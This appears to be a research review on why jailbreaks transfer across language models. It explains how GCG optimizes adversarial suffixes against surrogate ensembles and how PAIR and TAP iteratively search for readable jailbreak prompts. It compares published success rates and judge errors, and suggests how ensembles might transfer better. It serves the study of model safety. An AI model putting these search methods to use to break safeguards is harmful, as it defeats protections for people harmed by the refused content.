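# Surrogate ensembles and black-box search as ways of finding jailbreaks that work across language models

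## What a cross-model jailbreak is and how transfer is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for a phishing email. The training that teaches refusal is called safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others through automated search. Some jailbreaks also work on models other than the one they were found on, including models from other companies.

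An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between white-box and black-box access. An attacker with white-box access holds the model itself and can run it, read or change its parameters, and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, as is normal with a commercial service such as ChatGPT.

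An attacker who has only black-box access to the model they want to break (the target) can develop an attack on a model they can inspect (a surrogate) and hope that it also works on the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "direct" if it was built on the target and a "transfer" attack if it was built on another model.

Three automated search methods matter here. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that is often meaningless to a reader, and can optimize one suffix against several open models at once. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses an attacker language model to write readable prompts and revise them based on the target's replies. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling or capitalization of a single prompt many times and sends the variants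 until one succeeds.

A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests but not necessarily on many models, and a prompt that breaks ten models may do so for only one request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call transfer between requests "intra-model" and transfer between models "inter-model". They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on other requests to the same model. Transfer between models depended on direction, as suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, which was the harder of the two to break. A transfer rate therefore applies to a pair of models in one direction and is a poor measure of how similar they are.

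### Transfer between image classifiers

Research on transfer began with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees the same object while a classifier gives it a wrong label. According to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), Szegedy and colleagues first examined in 2013 whether such images also fool other classifiers, and Papernot and colleagues later trained substitute models to attack commercial ones. Liu and colleagues tested 100 photographs on five networks. When they altered an image to make one network give any wrong label, it also fooled another network in 61% to 95% of cases. When they aimed for a particular wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. They then averaged the predictions of four networks, altered each image until the average favored the chosen label,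 and tested the result on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 38% to 46% of images when it was one of the three closely related ResNets, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet.

This was a surrogate ensemble, meaning several surrogate models whose losses the attacker combines while optimizing one input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) argues that an image that fools every model in the ensemble is more likely to fool another model. It reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Transfer may also depend on how closely related the models are. Whenever Liu and colleagues held out a ResNet, the other two ResNets were still in the ensemble, which could explain part of the gap between the ResNets and GoogLeNet.

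Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that separately trained networks fail on the same image because image data contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Any two classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn similar ones. To test this, they altered photographs until a standard classifier mislabeled them, recorded the wrong labels as if they were true, and trained new classifiers on the result. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such a classifier still scored 43.7% on ordinary photographs with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes. Across five network designs, the original adversarial examples transferred more often to those that learned more from this kind of data.

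Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with attacks built not to transfer. He searched for changes to an image that would fool one classifier while ten others, trained for the same task, still classified it correctly. The resulting images fooled the original classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. For a standard attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and argued that it strengthened the link between transfer and shared features, because new classifiers trained on the non-transferring images learned almost nothing about the real classes. On either reading, the same classifier was vulnerable to both transferable and non-transferable attacks, and the search objective determined which kind was found.

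### Two hypotheses and four observations

The same two explanations may apply to language models. The shared-weakness hypothesis is that models fail on the same prompts because they learned from overlapping text and went through similar safety training. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, explains its own results this way, saying that readable prompts "target similar vulnerabilities across LLMs" because developers generally train the models on similar data. The model-specific hypothesis is that each model has its own gaps, left by the accidents of its training, and a search finds a different one each time. Both can be true at once, as they were for Nakkiran's classifiers, so the question is how much of the observed failure each explains.

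Papers report four different things as evidence about transfer, and they are easy to confuse. The first is prompt transfer, where the same prompt, unchanged, breaks two models. Cai and colleagues formally define a prompt as transferring if the replies of both the original model and the new one meet a fixed criterion of harm. The second is method transfer, where a search procedure breaks two models when someone runs it afresh on each, perhaps with different prompts. The third is that two models tend to fail to refuse the same requests, whatever the wording. The fourth is that two models have the same attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds.

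An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose someone writes two versions of each of three harmful requests and sends the six prompts to two models.

| Request | Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | complies | refuses |
| 1 | 1b | refuses | complies |
| 2 | 2a | complies | refuses |
| 2 | 2b | refuses | complies |
| 3 | 3a | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | 3b | refuses | refuses |

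Each model breaks on two of the six prompts, a success rate of 33%, but no prompt breaks both. The method still transfers perfectly, because trying both wordings breaks both models on requests 1 and 2. The models also agree on which requests are easy. The success rate depends on how successes are counted. Any-of-several scoring counts a request as broken if at least one of its prompts works, so each model's rate rises to 67%, or two of the three requests, with no change in its behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method 392 sampled replies per request in which to succeed and the other method only one.

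Prompt transfer best separates the two hypotheses when it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated models that each break on half of a set of prompts will both break on about a quarter of it by chance. The shared-weakness hypothesis predicts clearly more overlap than that, while the model-specific hypothesis predicts roughly the chance figure, at least for prompts optimized hard against a single model. Six prompts are too few to distinguish the hypotheses, because two unrelated models that each break on two of the six will have no broken prompt in common 40% of the time. The transfer rate also needs a stated denominator. If 50 of 100 prompts break the surrogate and 20 of those 50 also break the target, the transfer rate is 40% of the successful prompts or 20% of all prompts, and either is reasonable to report.

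Method transfer doesn't show whether models share weaknesses or each has its own, because a good search would find a jailbreak for each model in either case. Only testing whether the prompts that work on one model also work on the others can distinguish the two. Equal success rates are even weaker evidence of shared weaknesses, since two models can have the same rate while failing on entirely different prompts.

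If models agree about which requests are hard to refuse, that is some evidence of a shared weakness, but the cause may lie in the requests themselves. Ball and colleagues found that, within a single model, many different suffixes worked on some requests while other requests were still refused. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Any sensible model will answer that question, so two models both answering it is not evidence of a shared weakness. Ball and colleagues guard against this problem in their transfer plots by leaving out requests that a model already answers without a suffix.

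### The judge behind the success rate

An attack success rate also depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges against the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak it misses.

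| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Refusal-phrase check used for GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

The refusal-phrase check looks for stock refusal wording and counts any reply without it as a success, so an evasive or meaningless answer can pass. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open classifier, because they would rather miss real jailbreaks than count false ones, but it missed nearly half of the real ones. All these error rates are rough because they come from only about 50 jailbreaks and 50 other replies.

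Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects such errors to the reported figure. If α is the true success rate, FP the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate, then on average

measured ASR = (1 − FN) × α + FP × (1 − α).

If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests, the error rates in the table imply that the refusal-phrase check would measure a success rate of about 29% and Llama Guard about 12%. At a true rate of 50%, they would measure about 54% and 30%. Even for a model that never complied, the phrase check would measure 23%. This matters for transfer because the interesting targets are often those that are rarely jailbroken, and for these targets false positives can make up most of the apparent successes.

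Using the same judge for every model does not remove the difficulty, because its error rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are each actually jailbroken half the time and the judge is right on 80% of replies from both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge detects 76% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies on one model, against 90% and 30% on the other. They also cite a real case in which Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made that error with other models. Such an error can look like a weakness specific to one model.

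The largest recent hand check of automatic judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under direct requests and several attacks, including GCG, PAIR and best-of-N. The labelers counted a reply as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would not have worked. On these replies, four widely used judges did on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The labelers saw only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the result does not cover the plain refusals that judge had screened out. By the paper's counts, the labelers agreed with that judge on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). Ball and colleagues, by contrast, report 98.65% agreement between people and their own judge, a larger language model. Both findings can be true if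 most of a judge's mistakes are among the replies it flags as harmful.

False positives from the judge most inflate the measured success of methods that send many prompts. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the *Coin Flip* experiments, and the judge could wrongly count any harmless reply as a success. A judge that makes this mistake once in a thousand times would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 harmless replies, and a single one is enough if the scoring counts a request as jailbroken when any attempt succeeds.

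## Experiments that optimize one prompt against several open models

The best-known evidence that one unchanged prompt can jailbreak many language models comes from the paper that introduced GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Zou, Wang and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models and then sent them to ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial systems, several of which answered requests they normally refused.

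*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) had already used gradients to automatically find short "triggers", token sequences that change a model's output on many different inputs. According to Zou and colleagues, triggers found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger version, and about half of a later set of three-token prompts for toxic text, also made on GPT-2, worked on OpenAI's davinci-002. But those models had not been trained to refuse, and before GCG, automatic search had mostly failed against models that had.

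### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the 2023 experiments. For each request, Zou and colleagues wrote a short opening for the reply that agrees to help and restates what the user asked for. The search tries to find a suffix that makes this opening more likely. They reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to answer. A full harmful answer would be a less suitable target, because each request has many possible answers and an answer written for one request is no use for another. Without the restatement, a suffix could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

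A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss(suffix) = −log P(affirmative opening | request + suffix).

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to begin this way, and a loss of 2.3 means a chance of about one in ten. The attacker wants the loss as low as possible.

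Text is harder to optimize than an image because tokens can't change by small amounts. The LLaMA models used in the 2023 experiments have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 640,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token suffix. Testing all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG first computes a gradient as if the choice of token could vary smoothly, to estimate how each possible replacement at each position would change the loss. These estimates are rough because real replacements aren't small changes, so GCG uses them only to list promising replacements at each position. It then randomly samples from these replacements, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact loss, and adopts the suffix with the lowest loss. The 2023 experiments tested 512 candidates per step and ran for 500 steps.

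An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way as GCG but chose which position to change before looking at replacements, which made it less effective. When Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

The gradient's contribution is less clear. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. On one small open model, they replaced the gradient's proposals with random ones and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. At least in that setting, the attack's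 success seems to have come mostly from the exact test of each candidate.

To make a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the losses for all of them and looks for a single suffix that lowers the total. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far. Several models can enter the sum in the same way:

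total loss(suffix) = sum, over all requests and all surrogate models, of the loss for that request on that model.

GCG also adds the models' gradients, after scaling them so that none can dominate the list of proposals. Adding gradients is simple only if the models share a tokenizer, so it is convenient to choose surrogates from one family.

An example with invented losses shows how summing the losses affects which suffix is chosen. Suppose there are two surrogates and one request, and a step has produced three candidate suffixes, A, B and C.

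| Candidate | Loss on model 1 | Loss on model 2 | Sum | Chance that both models open affirmatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6% |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 15% |
| C | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 7% |

GCG adopts B, although A is the best candidate for model 1 and C for model 2. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the suffix with the lowest sum has the best chance of working on both models at once. Averaging the probabilities would have ranked B last, because A makes an affirmative opening 45% likely on average, C 42% and B only 39%. The logarithm heavily penalizes any suffix that rarely works on one of the models, so the method favors suffixes that work on all the surrogates.

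### The 2023 transfer test

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes, from different random starting points, on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, two sizes of an open chat model. They optimized another suffix on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. All four are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, so the ensemble was less varied than one might expect from four models. Each optimization used 25 harmful requests, and the test used 388 others.

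| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna suffix (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix (only one made) | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
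| Any of these four prompts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Every model in the table is long out of date, but the results established that prompts can transfer between language models on a large scale. A string optimized on two small open models raised GPT-4's compliance rate from 8% to about a third, and the search used no queries to GPT-4. Open models were even more vulnerable, and several complied with nearly all requests.

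The last row counts a request as a success if any of four prompts works. Three of the prompts use one suffix each, and the fourth uses all three joined together. The paper calls this an "ensemble", but it is different from the surrogate ensemble used to build the suffixes. For PaLM-2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful, which allowed up to 32 replies per request. For the GPT and Claude models, they used settings meant to give the same reply every time.

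The paper's text also gives figures that differ from its table. The introduction mentions success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overview of results gives 87.9% and 53.6%, where the table has 86.6% and 46.9%. The table is the better source because it includes the number of requests and how each row was scored.

The Vicuna row and the Vicuna and Guanaco row give only weak evidence that more surrogates improve transfer. The rate on Claude-1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the rate on GPT-4 fell. The comparison is also uneven, because the Vicuna figures are for the better of two suffixes, while the Vicuna and Guanaco figures come from a single one. With 388 test requests, the rate for any one suffix is accurate to within about five percentage points, but the experiment gives almost no information about how much the rate would differ for another suffix made the same way from a different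 random start.

Ball and colleagues found that some suffixes worked on many more requests than others made on the same model. When they tried to predict whether a suffix made for one request would work on another, the similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation. A statistical model that also accounted for how easy each request was and how strong each suffix was in general explained 61% to 79%. Claude-1's jump may therefore be due to Guanaco, or to one suffix that happened to be unusually strong. Finding out which would require many suffixes for each set of surrogates, all made with the same number of steps.

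Joining the suffixes into one longer string also affected the models differently. It more than doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 compared with the Vicuna suffix, but did worse than either short suffix on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification.

Three of the four prompts have known success rates on GPT-4 of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. The any-of-several row shows that at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%. The prompts must have tended to succeed on the same requests, so the test partly measured how firmly GPT-4 refused each request, whatever the suffix. Rewording a request could also change the outcome. One of the paper's authors spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request on which the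 attack on GPT-3.5 had failed, and brought the success rate close to 100%.

### Overfitting to the surrogates

Zou and colleagues also tracked the four-model run as it progressed. In the first half, the loss on the surrogates fell steeply and the success rate on commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss leveled off and the success rate began to fall, which they saw as a sign of overfitting. The early steps seem to produce changes that work on many models, while the later ones reduce the loss slightly by fitting details of the four surrogates.

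An attacker without access to the target can see the surrogate loss but not the transfer rate, so they can't tell when to stop optimizing. Zou and colleagues took the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, which was past the best point for transfer according to their own curve. Their rates may understate what the same method could have achieved. Testing suffixes on the target to choose the stopping point would have raised the rates, but the attack would no longer have relied on transfer alone.

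Overfitting is also relevant to the two hypotheses because it suggests that a single search can exploit both kinds of weakness, one after the other. If a suffix keeps improving on Vicuna while getting worse on GPT-4, it must be exploiting a weakness that GPT-4 lacks.

### What a successful ensemble attack says about shared weaknesses

Zou and colleagues suggested that any language models trained on similar sources may show some of this behavior, because the suffixes sometimes worked even on Google's chatbot Bard and on Claude, which were probably built quite differently from Vicuna. The results partly support this shared-weakness hypothesis, but the way the suffixes were found limits how much support they provide.

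The summed loss selects for weaknesses that the surrogates have in common. In the toy example, GCG rejected A and C because each worked on only one model. Finding a suffix that works on both surrogates therefore shows that such suffixes exist, but not what fraction of the surrogates' weaknesses they make up. Two models could have almost entirely different weaknesses and still share a vast number of jailbreaks, because there are so many possible suffixes. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different suffixes of 20 tokens. If only one in 10^50 of them broke both surrogates, there would still be 10^40 that did.

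Success on a model outside the ensemble is stronger evidence, because GCG did not optimize for that model. It shows that whatever the suffix exploits extends beyond the surrogates. It still does not show that most of the new model's weaknesses are shared, because the search discarded the suffixes that would have revealed differences. Nakkiran's non-transferring image attacks show the same bias in reverse. To estimate how common shared weaknesses are, researchers could optimize many suffixes on one model alone, with no reward for working elsewhere, and count how many break a second model. The runs by Ball and colleagues come closest to this, and their results depended strongly on which model the suffixes were optimized on.

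The surrogates may also share a quite ordinary weakness, since any model that follows instructions well will tend to follow one about how to start its reply. Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained readable fragments that amounted to an instruction to begin by agreeing, and had the impression that this happened more often when they optimized over several requests and models. The plain-language version of that instruction worked almost every time on Pythia-12B, an open model, and raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%, but it never worked on Claude or PaLM-2. So the GCG suffixes added a great deal, though perhaps by exploiting a weakness that people already knew about.

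Another possible explanation for the high success rates on GPT-3.5 is that Vicuna was trained on replies from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues pointed out that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. If Vicuna learned ChatGPT's refusal behavior from those replies, a suffix that breaks Vicuna may work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is partly a copy of ChatGPT. In that case, the high rates would be weak evidence of transfer to unrelated models.

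The 2023 table only partly fits this explanation. The Vicuna suffix did about as well on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5, although PaLM-2's rate benefited from the eight sampled replies. Lineage also doesn't obviously explain why adding Guanaco helped so much on Claude-1. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the explanation directly by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on those models improved. In a similar experiment in the same paper, suffixes optimized on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models. But the lineage explanation predicts a gain on Claude in particular, and an average over all the targets can't show this. Later experiments on distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, test the explanation more directly.

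Low success rates are also hard to interpret, because a filter may block the prompt and leave the model's own weaknesses untested. Claude-2 complied with only about 8 of the 388 requests under any of the four prompts. Zou and colleagues thought a content filter in front of Claude's chat interface might have lowered their success, because in many cases the system produced no reply. They believed the filter did not apply to the version for software developers.

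### The failed generalization of 2024

Meade and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of universal transfer across 13 open models. Open models removed some of the uncertainty of the commercial tests because no hidden filter could affect the results, and the researchers could also optimize suffixes on the targets themselves. Transfer between the models was inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that suffixes optimized on one model cannot be assumed to break others.

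A model's vulnerability depended mainly on how developers had taught it to refuse. Some models had learned only from examples of good replies, which the paper calls alignment by fine-tuning. Others had also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies, which it calls alignment by preference optimization. The models trained only by fine-tuning often refused plain harmful requests and so looked safe, but they were highly vulnerable to suffixes. Most suffixes optimized on them also worked on new requests from five subject areas. Models with preference training were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when Meade and colleagues optimized the suffix directly on them.

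The last finding affects how to interpret cases where a suffix optimized on model A fails on model B. If a suffix optimized on B breaks B easily, the two models probably have different weaknesses. If GCG cannot break B even with full access to it, the failure shows only that B resists this kind of attack. Much of the failed transfer to preference-trained models seems to be of the second kind, so it is evidence against universal transfer but gives little support to the model-specific hypothesis.

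It also changes how the 2023 results should be interpreted, because Vicuna and Guanaco were both fine-tuned on example replies alone. Attacks that transfer between models trained this way may exploit a weakness that this training leaves in place, and which other models may not share.

Llama-2-Chat does not fit this division neatly. Meta trained it on human preferences, yet Zou and colleagues reported that a single suffix optimized on it worked for 84 of 100 new requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports that five suffixes, two of them made on Llama-2-Chat itself, with three attempts each, broke the model on only 42 of 100 requests. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the suffixes may have differed in quality, so neither figure is a settled measure of how vulnerable the model is.

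### Newer tests of suffix transfer

Results from testing the 2023 GCG suffixes on later models are poor evidence about those models if developers have blocked those exact strings. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication, and wrote on the project's website that some of the strings would probably stop working. Later tests are more informative if they include new suffixes.

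Luo and Han used both. Two of their five suffixes came from the 2023 paper's public code, one was newly made on Vicuna-7B, and the other two were those made on Llama-2-Chat. They tried each suffix three times on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of the 15 attempts worked. They also tried each plain request, without a suffix, 15 times to measure how much repetition achieves on its own. They ran the same test on I-GCG, a later variant of GCG, and on an "adaptive" attack that combines a handwritten template with an optimized suffix. The table gives the percentage of requests broken.

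| Prompts (15 attempts per request) | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG suffixes | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| I-GCG suffixes | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Adaptive template and suffix | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |

Some of the GCG suffixes were optimized on Vicuna and Llama 2, so those two columns don't measure pure transfer. GCG's success rate falls steeply across the other four columns. Assuming the suffixes broke every request that plain repetition broke, they also broke 43 of the remaining 44 on GPT-3.5, but only 8 of the remaining 93 on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, they did no better than asking plainly. The difference between 2% and 5% is three requests, which could easily be chance.

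GPT-3.5 is unusually vulnerable, as it was in 2023. This may be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. But GPT-3.5 also answered 56 of the 100 requests when someone simply asked 15 times, so it may just be easy to break. Luo and Han note that some of those requests may no longer violate developers' policies.

Suffixes can also make a model refuse more. On Llama 3.1, plain requests succeeded 22% of the time, while requests with I-GCG suffixes succeeded only 8% of the time. A suffix optimized to suppress refusal on one model seems to have encouraged it on another, which is hard to explain if models share most of their weaknesses.

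The adaptive attack produced a different ranking of the models. It broke Llama 3.1 on every request and Llama 2 on almost none, though both come from Meta. It was also far more successful on Claude Sonnet 4 than on GPT-4o, while the GCG suffixes did slightly better on GPT-4o. These rankings suggest that some models have weaknesses that others lack, because the order would be the same for every attack if the models differed only in their general resistance to jailbreaks. The adaptive attack's 44% success rate on Claude also shows that Claude's resistance to GCG suffixes does not extend to every prompt prepared in advance.

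Transfer to GPT-5, released in 2025, appears to be weaker still. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31.33% of the time on GPT-4.1, about twice the 16.33% for plain requests, but 0% of the time on GPT-5. All the other established attacks in that comparison, including PAIR, also scored zero on GPT-5, so the result does not show that suffixes in particular had stopped working. The paper's own new attack reached 18.67% on GPT-5, so the model could still be jailbroken.

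Hofer and colleagues show most clearly how far suffixes transfer between recent models, although they studied prompt injection. Their attack counts as successful when an agent carries out the attacker's planted instruction, such as sending an unauthorized email. The test software checks whether the email was sent, so the figures do not depend on a judge's reading of a reply. But the test measures whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not whether it answers a request it should refuse.

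They used a single small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to optimize tokens placed before and after the planted instruction. They then tested these tokens on seven other models, using only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. Some attacks targeted one task, and others had to work across many.

| Target | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
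| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept much of their success rate within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but nearly always failed on other companies' models. The Qwen models' common origin is a more likely explanation than size alone, since the largest Qwen models were still fairly vulnerable. The other companies' models may also simply have been better trained against planted instructions. A search that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded in between 4% and 5% of attempts, several times the rate for transferred GCG strings.

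The attacks made for many tasks also transferred better. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about 76% of the success rate they had on the surrogate, compared with 40% for attacks made for one task. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they kept 16%, compared with 3%. This fits the selection argument. A string that must work in many situations cannot rely much on the details of any one of them, which seems to also make it less dependent on the details of one model.

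By the same reasoning, a suffix optimized on several models from different developers should transfer better than one optimized on Qwen3-4B alone. Hofer and colleagues used a single surrogate with four billion parameters, and Luo and Han made their new suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023, so neither group tested this with recent open models. Their low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude show that suffixes from small or old surrogates rarely transfer to these models. A varied ensemble of newer surrogates might do better, especially if the attacker stopped the search before it overfitted.

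## Experiments in which one language model searches for prompts against another

GCG needs the weights of at least one model, and most of its suffixes are meaningless to a reader. People who jailbreak chatbots by hand write a prompt in ordinary language, read the refusal and try a different wording. PAIR automates this with a second language model, the attacker model. PAIR needs only the target's replies, so the search can run on a commercial service without a surrogate. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's loop into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

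### The PAIR loop

In PAIR, Chao and colleagues give the attacker model a harmful request and general instructions for the task. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies to it, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it is not, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of how to improve the prompt, and then a new candidate. The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

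The attacker model can use its full history of attempts, but the target receives each prompt with no earlier conversation. A successful search therefore produces a single prompt, which is easy to test on other models.

One run of the loop is called a stream. Chao and colleagues normally ran 30 streams per request, each with at most three rounds, so a search could send up to 90 queries. GCG evaluates about 256,000 candidates per request with its standard settings.

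### How TAP branches and prunes

In TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt instead of one. An evaluator model removes revisions that change what was originally requested before any are sent to the target. It then scores the target's replies, and TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

Mehrotra and colleagues used four revisions per prompt, kept at most ten prompts after each round, and allowed ten rounds. The table shows how a search might go with these settings if it found no jailbreak in the first three rounds. The number of off-topic candidates is invented.

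| Round | Prompts at the start | Candidates written | On topic and sent to the target | Kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 15 | 10 |

The attacker model has written 44 candidates, but the target has received only 25. Even if every candidate stayed on topic, the target would receive at most 340 queries over ten rounds: 4 in the first, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight.

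PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning, so each PAIR stream is a single path down the tree. Mehrotra and colleagues added branching and pruning because they saw two problems with PAIR. Most of the prompts its attacker model wrote were off topic, and an off-topic prompt in the history made the next one more likely to be off topic too. The parallel streams also produced many near-duplicate prompts, probably because every stream starts from the same conversation.

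### Success rates on the models of 2023 and 2024

The table gives the percentage of requests for which each search found a jailbreak. The first two columns of figures come from Chao and colleagues, who tested PAIR on two sets of requests. The last two come from Mehrotra and colleagues.

| Target | PAIR, 100 requests | PAIR, 50 requests | PAIR in TAP's test | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 100 | 94 | 98 |
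| Llama 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 60 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 62 | 60 | 90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 44 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 78 | 94 |
| PaLM-2 | – | – | 86 | 98 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 72 | 81 | 96 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 6 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 24 | 60 |

These models are now history, and so is PAIR's success rate, which was zero in the GPT-5 comparison mentioned earlier.

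PAIR's figures differ between columns partly because the tests used different requests, attacker models and judges. The 100-request test used Mistral's open model Mixtral as the attacker model and Llama Guard, which misses nearly half of real jailbreaks, as the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues used the 50-request set, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The choice of test made a far larger difference for GCG, whose success rate on Llama 2 was 54% in Chao and colleagues' 50-request test and 2% in their 100-request test.

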